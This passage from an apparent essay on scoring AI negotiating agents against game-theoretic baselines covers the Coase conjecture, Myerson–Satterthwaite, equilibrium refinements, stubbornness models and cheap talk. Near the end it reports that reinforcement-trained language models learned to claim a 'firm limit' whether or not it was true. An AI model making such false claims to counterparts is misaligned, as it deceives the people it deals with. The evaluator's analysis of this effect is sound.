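In this equilibrium, the seller's concession separates buyers by value. Those who value the item at 100 pay 75, and those who value it at 50 get the lower price a round later. The concession isn't a reward for anything the buyer has given up, since he makes no offers.

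Every buyer would like the seller to think that his value is 50, and saying so costs nothing. Refusing a price costs a buyer with a high value more than a buyer with a low value. If the opening price is 75, a buyer with a value of 100 gives up a certain gain of 25 by waiting, while a buyer with a value of 50 gives up nothing. Ausubel and colleagues therefore describe delay as a credible signal of a low value that makes the seller willing to reduce her price. Wolitzky proves more generally that, for any range of possible values, if one buyer is willing to accept a price, every buyer with a higher value is certain to accept it.

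If all trades happened immediately, the average total gain would be 80. In equilibrium, the seller gets 55 and the buyer gets 15 on average, and the other 10 is lost to sorting because buyers with a value of 50 have to wait. Neither party could have done better given the other's policy, so the delay alone isn't evidence that either negotiated badly.

### The Coase conjecture

The seller can charge 75 in round one only because waiting is expensive. If she could change her price more often, a refusal would cost the buyer less. Suppose that there is no last round and that a full day's delay halves the value of a deal. Dilmé's solution for this case gives the following prices:

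| Time between quotes | Discount factor | First price | Second price | Seller's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.5 | 75 | 50 | 55 |
| One hour | 0.972 | 51.4 | 50 | 50.3 |
| One minute | 0.9995 | 50.02 | 50 | 50.0 |

A seller who can requote every minute earns almost exactly what she would earn if she knew the buyer's value was 50. This is an instance of the Coase conjecture. *Durability and Monopoly* (Coase, 1972) considers a monopolist selling a durable good to many buyers, but the mathematics is the same for one buyer whose value the seller doesn't know. After selling to the keenest buyers, the monopolist wants to cut the price for the rest. Buyers foresee this and wait, so the monopolist competes with its own future prices.

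Wolitzky explains why the seller doesn't lower her price slowly. If she skips one price in a slow series, she receives all her later income one interval sooner and loses only a small price difference on the few buyers who would have bought in that interval. When intervals are short, the gain exceeds the loss, so she would depart from any slow schedule.

Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson proved a version of the conjecture in *Foundations of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (1986). If the buyer's lowest possible value is known to exceed the seller's cost, as in the example, the result holds in every equilibrium. Otherwise it holds only in equilibria where the buyer's response to a new low price doesn't depend on earlier prices, and the game has other equilibria too.

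The result also depends on there being no deadline. With a discount factor of 0.9 and unlimited rounds, the seller's best strategy is to ask for 55 and then 50, a concession of 5, which earns her 51. If the game ends after two rounds, with the same buyer and discount factor, her best strategy is to ask for 100 both times, conceding nothing, which earns her 56. She can't cut the price after the last round, so the buyer has less to gain by waiting.

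Relative patience also matters. Dilmé shows that if the seller becomes ever more patient while the buyer's discount factor stays the same, the seller eventually captures the whole surplus.

The conjecture can also fail if every buyer can leave at any time for an alternative that is worth something to him. Wolitzky summarises a result by Board and Pycia that the seller then charges the full monopoly price and never lowers it. If some buyers waited for a cut, the seller would never price below the lowest value among them. The buyer with that value would gain nothing by waiting, so he should have left already. The same reasoning then applies to the buyer with the next-lowest value, and so on until nobody waits.

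Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) describes how Tabarrok and Groseclose tested the conjecture on e-books, which last indefinitely, cost little to supply and are easy to reprice. They used the prices of public-domain books to estimate the cost of supplying an e-book. Other e-books started at prices well above that cost, kept selling over many periods, and didn't fall steadily in price. Tabarrok thinks publishers can commit to not cutting prices, while Groseclose favours Board and Pycia's explanation. A publisher facing thousands of readers has more reason to protect a reputation for firm prices than a person selling one camera, so the result is weaker evidence about single negotiations. It does show that an evaluator can't assume sellers are unable to commit to a price just because they can change it quickly.

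### The limit on efficient trade

In the two-round game, a deal is always worth making, because even the lower value exceeds the seller's cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when both sides have private limits and may have no surplus to divide, some worthwhile deals will fail under any bargaining rules, however well the parties bargain.

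The revelation principle lets the proof cover all bargaining rules. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could privately ask both parties for their limits, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the result. Neither party would gain by lying to the mediator. If one could, it could also have gained by changing its policy in the original game, which an equilibrium rules out. It is therefore enough to show that no scheme that leaves both parties without a reason to lie can produce every worthwhile trade.

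A mediator can get honest reports by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither party's report affects the price that party faces. But each party then receives the entire gain from trade, so the mediator has to add an amount equal to that gain. Ausubel and colleagues show that any other honest and fully efficient scheme gives the parties the same expected payoffs, apart from fixed fees. The fees can't cover the shortfall, because a seller with the highest possible cost and a buyer with the lowest possible value expect to gain little or nothing and would refuse to take part if the fees exceeded that gain.

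If both limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100, as in the sealed-offer game described earlier, an outsider would have to contribute at least 16.7 on average, equal to the average gain from all worthwhile trades. Without that money, the best equilibrium under any rules produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. If the seller's cost is 50 and the buyer's value is 70, she asks for about 58, he offers 55, and they don't trade, losing a gain of 20. This equilibrium achieves 84% of the possible gains because the failed trades are the least valuable.

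Even 84% is optimistic for negotiators who can keep talking. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that in 7 cases out of 32, the sealed offers reveal that both parties could gain from a trade, but the rules forbid it. Both would then want to reopen the negotiation, and if they expected to be able to, they would make different initial offers.

The theorem requires that the parties' limits be independent of each other, that their possible ranges overlap, and that every limit within each range be possible. The parties must also be risk-neutral and free to walk away. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4, the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops the assumption that each party's satisfaction rises one for one with money, and finds that full efficiency is often possible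 if satisfaction doesn't depend too strongly on private information.

Where the conditions do hold, no two self-interested negotiators could reach a deal every time there is a surplus, so an evaluator who expects this is setting an impossible standard. A failed deal counts against an agent only if a better policy would have led to an agreement.

### What the evaluator has to assume

An equilibrium baseline is exact for the game the evaluator wrote down, but real negotiations seldom have written rules. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that people often bargain with no fixed order of offers, and the order can greatly affect the outcome. They show that if only one party may make offers and delay makes a deal worth less, that party gets the whole surplus, however impatient she is. If only the camera seller could make offers, the seller would get 260 instead of 231.58.

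The evaluator also has to know what both parties want. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that many people would refuse an insultingly low offer even if it left them better off. If the payoffs leave out this preference, the calculation will produce offers that such people will reject. But in Rubinstein's game, the option to leave for another buyer or seller doesn't change the outcome if that deal is worth less than the party's equilibrium payoff. For example, a camera buyer who expects to gain 28.42 can't get a better price by pointing to another camera that would gain him 20.

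When there is private information, the parties must also start from the same probabilities, and each must know that the other does. In the two-round game, the seller asks for 75 and then 50 if the initial chance that the buyer's value is 100 is between 50% and 75%. She asks for 50 at once if the chance is lower, and for 100 in both rounds if it is higher. An evaluator who used 80% when the parties believed 70% would therefore treat the correct concession of 25 as a mistake.

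Each party must expect the other to reason correctly and to expect the same of them. The buyer refuses prices above 75 because he predicts that the seller will cut to 50. If he mistakenly thought she would hold at 75, waiting would be worth only 12.5 to him, and he would accept any price up to 87.5. The seller could then earn 62.5 by opening at 87.5 and cutting to 50 after a refusal.

Finally, neither party can bind itself in advance. If the seller could commit to a price of 100 in both rounds, a buyer with a value of 100 would have no reason to wait, and the seller would earn 60 instead of 55. Without commitment, this policy fails because after a refusal she would rather sell for 50 than not sell at all. A shop with a well-known rule against discounts may be able to commit in this way. An evaluator whose baseline leaves out this ability will count the shop's refusal to cut its price as a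 mistake.

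## What if the bargaining game has many equilibria?

Even when an evaluator specifies the rules, the payoffs and the parties' initial beliefs, the game may have more than one equilibrium, each with its own ideal concession. The two-round game and Rubinstein's alternating-offers game each have only one, but small changes to either can produce many.

### Simultaneous demands and sealed offers

In Nash's demand game, described earlier, both parties state their demands at the same time and get nothing if the demands exceed the surplus. In the camera sale, every exact split of the 60 is an equilibrium. Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that there are also infinitely many equilibria in which the parties randomise.

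Suppose each party demands either 18 or 42, and chooses 18 with probability 3/7. A demand of 18 always succeeds and a demand of 42 succeeds three times in seven, so each demand earns 18 on average and neither party can gain by changing its strategy. About a third of the time, both demand 42 and they reach no deal. A seller who loses the sale by demanding 42 may therefore have been following an equilibrium strategy.

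The sealed-offer game described earlier, in which the parties trade at the midpoint of their offers, also has many equilibria. Chatterjee and Samuelson presented it in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. In its most efficient equilibrium, called the linear equilibrium, the buyer offers two thirds of his value plus 8.3.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information* describes another family of equilibria, one for each price between 0 and 100. In the equilibrium at 50, for example, the buyer offers 50 if the item is worth at least that much to him, and 0 otherwise. The seller asks for 50 if her cost is no higher than that, and 100 otherwise. Neither has a reason to name a different price if the other will trade only at 50.

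Suppose the evaluated agent is a buyer who values the item at 80 and offers 60:

| Equilibrium | Ideal offer | Expected gain from ideal offer | Expected gain from offering 60 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 61.7 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 0.03 |
| Single price of 50 | 50 | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Single price of 70 | 70 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The offer nearly matches the one in the linear equilibrium, but it is 10 too generous if the single price is 50 and 10 too low if it is 70.

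*Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) found two infinite families of equilibria in this game, whose efficiency ranges from the best that private information allows down to zero. An equilibrium with a single price of 50 captures 75% of the possible gains from trade, one with a price of 70 captures 63%, and the linear equilibrium captures 84%. Theory alone is not grounds for choosing the linear equilibrium, but people's offers broadly resembled it in the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*. That is a reason to use it as the baseline when the counterpart behaves like those people.

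### Threats made with beliefs

When the party with private information makes offers, the other party's beliefs can deter some of those offers, as a threat would. In a variant of the two-round game, the buyer makes an offer in round one. If the seller refuses, she names a price in round two and the game ends. As before, the buyer's value is 100 with probability 0.6 and 50 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.5.

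The seller's best price in round two is again 50 or 100, depending on her belief about the value. After discounting, refusing is worth 25 to her if she is sure that the value is 50, and 50 if she is sure that it is 100. If she still puts the chance of 100 at 60%, refusing is worth 30.

Suppose the seller expects every buyer to offer 40. She learns nothing about a buyer's value from an offer of 40, and she accepts it because she expects only 30 from refusing. A buyer would rather offer 35, but the seller would take any unexpected offer as proof that his value is 100. She would refuse 35 and ask for 100 in round two, so he offers 40. No buyer makes an unexpected offer, so she never sees evidence against this belief.

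The same argument works for any shared offer from 30 to 50. Economists call beliefs like these optimistic conjectures, because the seller takes every surprise as a sign that the buyer can pay more. *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information* (Bikhchandani, 1992) observes that optimistic conjectures support most of the equilibria in models where the informed party makes an offer.

Suppose the evaluated seller accepts an offer of 35. Accepting is optimal if she thinks the probability that the buyer's value is 100 is below 70%. In an equilibrium where everyone expects an offer of 35, that probability is still 60%, so she is right to accept. If everyone expects 40 instead, and she should treat an offer of 35 as proof that the buyer's value is 100, accepting loses her 15. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what she should believe in this second case, because a buyer following that equilibrium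 would never offer 35.

*Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Mechanisms* (Pęski, 2019) shows that richer offers can sometimes remove this kind of threat. Two parties divide a pie that is part chocolate and part strawberry, and only one party's tastes are private. If they can propose only specific divisions, there may be an equilibrium in which the informed party does as badly as possible, because the other party responds to any unexpected proposal by assuming the tastes that hurt the informed party most. If they can also offer menus of divisions, and menus of such menus, all equilibria approach the same outcome as offers become more frequent. The informed party can then propose terms that the other would accept under either the punishing belief or the true one. Pęski (2024) explains that private information on both sides makes the analysis much harder, partly because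 offers can change beliefs.

### Unlimited rounds

A game with no last round can have many equilibria even if the uninformed party makes all the offers. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The gain from a deal could then be arbitrarily small, which economists call the "no gap" case.

In a stationary equilibrium, a buyer's decision to accept a price depends only on that price, not on earlier ones. Ausubel and colleagues work out such an equilibrium for this game. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the seller's first price is 4.2 if she can change it weekly and 1.6 if she can change it daily. Her expected profit is half her first price, so both fall when she can change the price more often, in line with the Coase conjecture.

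In another equilibrium, the seller opens near 50 and lowers her price extremely slowly. If she departs from this schedule, the buyer expects her to switch to the very low prices of the stationary equilibrium. Cutting faster would cost her nearly all her future profit, so she keeps to the schedule. The buyer gains little by waiting, so he buys at once if his value is comfortably above the opening price. The seller's expected profit is close to 25, the most she could earn by committing to a fixed price.

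In *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, Ausubel and Deneckere (1989) proved that every profit between zero and that maximum is possible in some equilibrium as the time between offers shrinks. Economists call such a result a folk theorem. If the parties take turns making offers, a similar theorem holds, except that a buyer with the highest possible value must keep at least half the surplus.

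If the buyer's lowest possible value were 1 instead of 0, there would normally be only one equilibrium outcome. The seller would eventually find it best to sell to all remaining buyers, and the evaluator could work backwards from there. All equilibria would then be stationary, so the evaluator wouldn't have to assume it. An evaluator's guess about whether the least eager buyer gains nothing or almost nothing can therefore determine whether the ideal opening price is close to 1 or could be as high as 50.

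Ausubel and colleagues doubt that economists should assume stationarity in the no-gap case. They draw a comparison with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players may each cooperate for as long as the other does. Stationarity would rule out this conditional cooperation, because no move could depend on what happened before. They argue that the assumption discards many of the effects that led economists to study repeated interaction.

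When both parties can make offers, stationarity and some further technical conditions also imply that a buyer who can bargain frequently never makes a serious offer. A serious offer would reveal a high value, and the seller would then hold out for about half of it, whereas the buyer can expect a price near zero if he stays silent. In the example, at 10% annual interest, this happens whenever offers come less than 21 months apart. An evaluator who used this baseline would count almost any serious offer from the buyer as a mistake.

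Even if both sides have complete information, whether bargaining has one equilibrium or many depends on how they value time. *Time Preferences and Bargaining* (2018) proves that alternating-offers bargaining has a single equilibrium if the parties have at least a weak bias towards the present, as most standard models of impatience assume. Some other preferences lead to many equilibria, including ones in which the parties gradually raise their offers and agree late.

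### What does an unexpected offer reveal?

Refinements reduce the number of equilibria, usually by restricting off-path beliefs. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced, strengthens perfect Bayesian equilibrium by requiring beliefs to be the limit of what Bayes' rule would give if players made rare mistakes. Both concepts rule out empty threats. In the buyer-offer game, for example, the seller can't credibly threaten to refuse 60, because refusing is never worth more than 50 to her. But sequential equilibrium doesn't specify which type is more likely to make a mistake, so every shared offer from 30 to 50 is still possible in equilibrium.

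The intuitive criterion of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps adds the condition that an observer should not attribute an unexpected move to a type that could not gain from it if another type could. This works well in Michael Spence's model of education, where study is easier for able workers. According to Ausubel and colleagues, with two types it selects the efficient equilibrium in which education reveals ability. In the buyer-offer game, it does not eliminate any shared offer. If the seller expects 40 and would accept 35, both kinds of buyer would gain by offering 35, so she can't rule out either.

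A stricter test, D1, compares how willing each type of buyer would be to risk a lower offer. A buyer who values the item at 50 gains 10 at a price of 40 and 15 at a price of 35, so he would switch to 35 if the seller accepted it more than two thirds of the time. A buyer who values it at 100 gains 60 at a price of 40 and 65 at a price of 35, so he would switch only if she accepted more than 92% of the time. Under D1, the seller must therefore conclude that an offer of 35 came from a buyer with a value of 50. She would then accept it, so D1 rules out the equilibrium at 40.

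Divinity, a condition from Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel, is less strict. It doesn't require the seller to be certain that the value is 50 after an unexpectedly low offer, but it doesn't let her raise her estimate of the chance that it is 100. She would then accept any offer above 30, which rules out every shared offer above 30 but not 30 itself.

Under D1, 30 fails too. After an offer of 27, the seller would infer that the buyer's value is 50 and accept, because waiting would be worth only 25. In the one equilibrium that passes D1, a buyer with a value of 50 offers 25. A buyer with a value of 100 offers 25 two thirds of the time and 50 otherwise. The seller always accepts 50, accepts 25 two thirds of the time, and asks for 100 if she refuses.

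In this equilibrium the seller should refuse 35. A buyer with a value of 50 expects to gain 16.7 by offering 25, so he wouldn't offer 35 and gain only 15, which means the offer must have come from a buyer with a value of 100. Accepting 35 was ideal when she expected that offer, but now it costs her 15. An evaluator who chooses a refinement is making a claim about what unexpected insistence or generosity reveals, and that claim partly determines the ideal concession.

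Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry proposed a different test, perfect sequential equilibrium. After an unexpected move, the seller looks for a group of types that would gain if she believed that exactly this group had made the move and responded accordingly. If there is such a group, she should adopt that belief.

Suppose the seller expects the equilibrium that passes D1, but the buyer offers 31. If she thinks both kinds of buyer would make this offer, she still puts the chance that the buyer's value is 100 at 60%, and she accepts because waiting is worth only 30 to her. A buyer with a value of 100 then gains 69 instead of 50, and a buyer with the lower value gains 19 instead of 16.7. Since both kinds gain from making the offer, her belief is consistent. The Grossman–Perry test therefore rejects the equilibrium that D1 selects, and no equilibrium of this game passes both tests.

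The Grossman–Perry test is attractive because it finds a coherent explanation for every unexpected move that has one. But Ausubel and colleagues point out that no equilibrium passes the test in alternating-offer bargaining with private values if the parties are patient enough. This is a serious gap in a benchmark for software agents, which can exchange offers in seconds and lose little by waiting.

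Bikhchandani restricted beliefs more directly by requiring them to be monotone. In the buyer-offer game, such a rule would prevent the seller from treating a lower offer as evidence of a higher value. It is easy to defend and eliminates every shared offer above 30. But Ausubel and colleagues note that his conditions also can't always be met.

Much of this work began with Ariel Rubinstein's analysis of a party who doesn't know how patient the other is. Rubinstein (1985), in *Choice of conjectures in a bargaining game with incomplete information*, showed that the outcome depends on how the parties interpret moves that should not occur. *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences* (1985) restricts these interpretations in ways that usually leave a single equilibrium. For instance, if the buyer rejects an offer and counters with terms that only a patient buyer would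 consider worth the delay, the seller should conclude that the buyer is patient.

His solution changes abruptly when uncertainty appears. Suppose offers are frequent, and a patient buyer discounts the future at the same rate as the camera seller, while an impatient one discounts it three times as fast. If the seller is certain that the buyer is impatient, the price is about 245. If there is any chance that the buyer is patient, the price falls to about 230. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2011), in *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining*, describe this jump as troubling. An evaluator who raises the probability of a patient buyer from 0 to 1% can move the ideal price by 15.

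Ausubel and Deneckere later proposed a refinement called assuredly perfect equilibrium, which always exists in finite games. Under it, the uninformed party attributes an unexpected move to the tougher type unless the weaker type also had a reason to make that move. Ausubel and colleagues report that it separates the types in Spence's education model, as the intuitive criterion does. But when a seller takes turns making offers with a buyer whose value is either high or low, both types of buyer make the same offers under the refinement. The low-value buyer would like to prove his type by waiting, but each refusal makes the seller more willing to cut her price, so the high-value buyer waits too rather than reveal himself. A refinement's success in one kind of game is therefore weak evidence that it will work in bargaining.

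### Smoothing and risk dominance

In Nash's demand game nobody has private information, so restricting beliefs doesn't help. Rasmusen describes how John Nash dealt with the problem in 1953, by replacing the sharp limit on total demands with a gradual one. Suppose that demands of x by the seller and y by the buyer succeed with probability h(x + y), which falls smoothly as the total rises. The seller chooses x to maximise x × h(x + y), and the buyer chooses y to maximise y × h(x + y). The best choices satisfy

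h = −x × h′  and  h = −y × h′

where h′ is the rate at which the probability changes as the total rises. Therefore x and y must be equal. As the fall in probability becomes steeper and approaches the original limit, each demand approaches 30, which corresponds to a price of 230.

The intuition is that the party with the larger share has more to lose. At a price of 240, the seller stands to gain 40 and the buyer 20. If either asks for slightly more, the added risk of failure costs the seller twice as much as the buyer. So if the seller is just willing to stop asking for more, the buyer still has a reason to push for a lower price.

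Rasmusen builds a model on the same idea, in which being tougher brings a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. Its only equilibrium is an even split. In his simplest example half of all negotiations break down, though he shows that other assumptions can make breakdowns arbitrarily rare.

Smoothing is plausible because real negotiators seldom know exactly how large the surplus is, but it doesn't always leave a single equilibrium. If very large demands have no chance of succeeding, it is still an equilibrium for both parties to demand everything and get nothing.

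Risk dominance, a criterion from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, compares two equilibria by how much each party would lose if it alone deviated. At 230, a seller who demands 40 instead of 30 loses the deal and so loses 30, and a buyer who settles for 20 instead of 30 loses 10. The product of the losses is 300. At 240, the seller would lose 10 by settling for 30, and the buyer would lose 20 by demanding 30, for a product of 200. The equilibrium at 230 risk-dominates the one at 240 because its product is larger. The criterion suits parties who are unsure which equilibrium the other expects.

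Neither method accounts for patience, because the demand game has only one round. If the parties took turns making offers and had discount factors of 0.9 for the seller and 0.4 for the buyer, the price would be 256.25. An evaluator who used the even split for such a negotiation would rate 230 as a good result for the seller, even though she had given up about 26.

### A small chance of stubbornness

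Another approach, which Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul analysed in 2000, adds a small probability that a party is stubborn, meaning it always demands the same share and never accepts less. Holding out then becomes evidence of stubbornness, though a rational party can imitate a stubborn one. Once a rational party changes its demand, it reveals that it isn't stubborn and soon has to give in. Bargaining so becomes a war of attrition, in which each party waits for the other to concede.

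If both parties in the camera sale demand 42 of the 60 and discount at 10% a day, either can get 18 by giving in, so waiting a day costs 1.8. A party gets 24 more if the other gives in first. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the other concedes at a rate of about 7.5% a day. If each party has an initial 1% chance of being stubborn, every rational party has conceded after about 61 days. Each rational party expects only 18, and delay consumes most of the rest of the 60.

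Suppose the seller now demands 36 and the buyer still demands 42. The buyer would get 24 by giving in, so he loses more by waiting, and he waits only if the seller concedes at 13.3% a day. She needs him to concede at only 10% a day. Because a rational seller would give in faster, holding out makes her look stubborn sooner than it does him. To balance this, the buyer must often give in at the start. If each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn, he does so about 68% of the time, and if the chance is one in 10,000, about 90%.

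As stubbornness becomes rarer, the party with the larger demand almost always accepts the more modest one at once. A party who demands half can therefore expect about half, if both are equally patient. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, report that Abreu and Gul's outcome is essentially unique and doesn't depend on exactly who can make offers when. They extend the analysis to parties whose actions affect each other before they agree, like two countries negotiating a trade treaty. A folk theorem holds in that setting without stubborn types, but adding them nearly determines the division, as long as the parties can sign binding contracts.

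Unlike abstract rules about beliefs, this approach gives a concrete reason why someone might insist on their terms. It also suits automated bargaining, where a company may have instructed its agent never to go below a certain price. Its weakness is that the evaluator has to choose which stubborn types are possible.

Abreu and colleagues show how much this choice matters in a model where the buyer may be patient or impatient. If stubborn parties only repeat a fixed demand, their result agrees with Rubinstein's 1985 solution. The parties usually settle almost immediately, and the seller does about as badly as if she knew the buyer was patient. They then allow for stubborn buyers who wait before making their first offer, which lets a patient buyer distinguish himself from an impatient one by staying silent. There is still only one equilibrium, but it involves considerable delay, and in many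 cases the seller does better. The abrupt change in Rubinstein's solution also disappears. A seller who waits when the buyer is silent may therefore be right under the second version of the model, even though she should settle quickly under the first.

Sanktjohanser (2017), in *Optimally Stubborn*, lets stubborn parties choose their initial demand but not change it afterwards. There are then many equilibria again, and however rare stubbornness becomes, a rational party's payoff can be any positive share up to one half. For example, if both parties randomise between demanding 30% and 80%, each expects about 37% of the surplus in the limit, or 22 in the camera sale. To get back to an even split, Sanktjohanser has to restrict beliefs again. Assuming that the parties learn nothing from an unexpected demand is enough. D1 also works, at least among symmetric equilibria with no more than two demands.

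### Reporting a range of scores

An evaluator who can't defend a single refinement can calculate the regret in every remaining equilibrium and report the lowest and highest values. Liang and Xu, by contrast, score their supply-chain negotiators against one selected equilibrium. The range is most useful when every equilibrium leads to the same verdict.

In the buyer-offer game, a buyer who values the item at 100 and offers 60 has conceded too much in every equilibrium. The seller would have accepted any offer above 50, so the buyer has overpaid by at least 10. If he offers 20, he has conceded too little in every equilibrium. The seller refuses because waiting is worth at least 25 to her, and the buyer then earns at most 25 when he could have earned at least 50.

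If he offers 35, his regret can be anything from 0 to 70. It is 0 if the seller expected that offer, and 70 if she expected 30 and treats 35 as proof that his value is 100, because he then loses the 70 he would have gained by offering 30. No equilibrium gives this buyer more than 70, so the range doesn't usefully limit how bad his offer could have been.

The sealed-offer game has the same problem. For a buyer with a value of 80, every offer from 0 to 80 is ideal in one of the single-price equilibria, so we can use the range to fault his offer only if it exceeds his value. In the no-gap case, the seller's expected profit in equilibrium can be anything from 0 to 25. Even a seller who could commit to a price would not earn more than 25 on average, so the range includes every average profit a sensible seller could earn.

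Refinements narrow these ranges, but they can also exclude the equilibrium the parties were playing. Reporting the range under each refinement lets a reader judge how much the verdict depends on the chosen rule for interpreting surprises. An evaluator may also be able to narrow the range by learning more about the negotiation, such as whether it has a deadline or whether both parties know a deal is worthwhile.

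Even a narrow range depends on both parties expecting the same equilibrium. Rationalizability is a weaker concept that drops this assumption. Suppose the buyer with a value of 80 thinks the seller is equally likely to insist on a price of 50 or of 70. On average, he gains 7.5 by offering 50, 6.25 by offering 60, and 8.5 by offering 70. Offering 70 is the best of the three, and offering 60 has a regret of 2.25. The evaluator gets a single score instead of a range only by assigning probabilities to the seller's possible policies and calculating the best response to them.

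## When does the same concession pass one test and fail the other?

The two-round game has only one equilibrium, so an evaluator scoring a seller doesn't have to choose among several. The same price can still pass one test and fail the other, because the best-response and equilibrium baselines rest on different assumptions about the buyer.

### Three plans against three buyers

As before, the buyer values the item at 100 with probability 0.6 and at 50 otherwise, and a sale in round two is worth half as much as one in round one. The myopic buyer accepts any price up to his value, and the stubborn buyer refuses any price above 50 in round one. The strategic buyer predicts the seller's second price and waits for it if he would gain more by waiting. The table gives the seller's average payoff from three plans.

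| Seller's plan | Myopic buyer | Stubborn buyer | Strategic buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, then 50 | 70 | 25 | 25 |
| 75, then 50 | 55 | 25 | 55 |
| 50 at once | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose the seller opens at 75. This is too low against the myopic buyer, who would have paid 100 if the item was worth that much to him. It is too high against the stubborn buyer, because asking for 50 at once would have earned her twice as much. Against the strategic buyer, 75 is the best opening price, because he would wait if she asked for more, and she would earn 5 less on average if she asked for 50.

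Judged separately from the opening, the cut from 75 to 50 is correct against the myopic and strategic buyers. Against the stubborn buyer, whose refusal reveals nothing, the seller opened too high and then conceded too much. Her total regret is 25, of which the opening accounts for 20 and the cut for 5.

The payoff of 25 for asking 100 and then 50 assumes that the strategic buyer is certain of the cut. A buyer following the equilibrium is uncertain, so if he values the item at 100, he accepts that price a third of the time, and the seller earns 40. Her regret is 15 against the equilibrium policy but 30 against a buyer who knows her plan. The regret of 30 is the relevant figure for an AI agent that uses the same plan with thousands of buyers, because they can tell each other about it.

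### "I cannot pay more than 50"

The two tests can also give different verdicts when the buyer only talks. Suppose the seller has one quote left and still thinks there is a 60% chance that the buyer's value is high (100). Before she names her price, the buyer says, "I cannot pay more than 50."

An evaluator using the best-response baseline needs to know how often each type of buyer says this. Suppose high-value buyers say it 20% of the time and low-value buyers 80%. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a high value falls to

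0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27

If the buyer makes the statement, a price of 100 would earn the seller 27 on average, while a price of 50 is sure to sell, so she should concede. If the buyer doesn't make it, the chance of a high value rises to 86% and she should ask for 100. Setting her price this way earns her 70 on average across all buyers, compared with 60 if she always asks for 100.

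Now suppose the buyer is strategic and can say the words without penalty. If saying them lowered the price to 50, every high-value buyer would say them. After hearing them, the seller would still believe there was a 60% chance that the buyer had a high value, so she would do better to ask for 100.

| Seller's price after hearing the words | High-value buyers say them 20% of the time, low-value buyers 80% | Every buyer says them |
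|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 27 | 60 |

This problem remains in equilibrium even if only some high-value buyers bluff. The seller's belief that the buyer has a high value must average 60% across the messages she might receive, so at least one message leaves it at 60% or higher, and she then asks for 100. A high-value buyer gains nothing by sending that message, so he would switch to any other message that had some chance of getting him a price of 50. In equilibrium, therefore, no message can offer that chance.

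The concession to 50 is therefore sound updating under the first assumption and capitulation under the second, even though the transcript is the same. The seller should concede if high-value buyers say the words less than two thirds as often as low-value buyers do. If low-value buyers say them 80% of the time, the threshold for high-value buyers is 53%.

In some tests the designer sets this frequency. Zhang and colleagues' software first fixes the simulated counterpart's action and price. It then picks a posture (concede, hold or pressure) at random, with odds that depend on the counterpart's type and on how the negotiation is going, and a language model writes a message to match. Aggressive counterparts that have conceded little are more likely to apply pressure late in the negotiation. This design makes firm language evidence about the counterpart, so an agent that ignores it makes a mistake.

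Trained negotiators may use such language differently. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small language models to bargain, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. In haggling over Craigslist items, the second stage raised the share of messages containing expressions such as "final offer" and "firm limit" to 13.3%. A model trained this way has a reason to claim a firm limit whenever the claim improves its outcome, whether or not it is true. If an evaluator estimated the 20% from honest buyers and the agent now faces trained ones, the true figure could be above 53%, in which case conceding would be wrong.

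### When free words can matter

Cheap talk is communication that is non-binding, unverifiable and has no direct effect on payoffs. *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) proves a general version of the result above. In its model, a buyer and a seller exchange any finite number of messages before the seller posts a price for one good. For every equilibrium, there is another in which the messages carry no information and each party gets the same payoff as in the original.

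Messages can still affect the price in this model, but they don't change what anyone earns. For example, if the seller's cost is 1 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 2, a buyer with a value of 0 can say so, and the seller may then refuse to sell instead of asking for 2. Earnings stay the same because that buyer wouldn't have bought at 2.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) tie a claim's credibility to the speaker's motives. A claim is self-signalling if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true. A buyer's claim to have a low value isn't self-signalling, because high-value buyers would also like to be taken for low-value ones. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) raises the same doubt about whether a negotiator should respond when the other side claims, unverifiably, to have received a better offer elsewhere.

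The theorem applies when the seller alone sets the price. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) added a round of cheap talk to an existing bargaining model and showed that it can affect the outcome. The sealed-offer game from earlier sections shows how. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and any single price can be an equilibrium, whatever the seller believes about the buyer. Suppose both parties expect a price of 50 if the buyer says he is keen and 30 if he says he isn't.

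The seller trades only if her cost is below the price, so the chance that she will sell is 50% if the buyer says he is keen and 30% if he says he isn't. A buyer who values the item at 90 expects to gain 20 by admitting that he is keen and 18 by denying it. For a buyer who values it at 60, the expected gains are 5 from admitting it and 9 from denying it. Buyers with values above 80 therefore say they are keen, and the rest say they aren't. Neither statement directly changes the buyer's payoff, but claiming to be reluctant gets a better price at the risk of losing the deal, and buyers with more to gain are less willing to take that risk.

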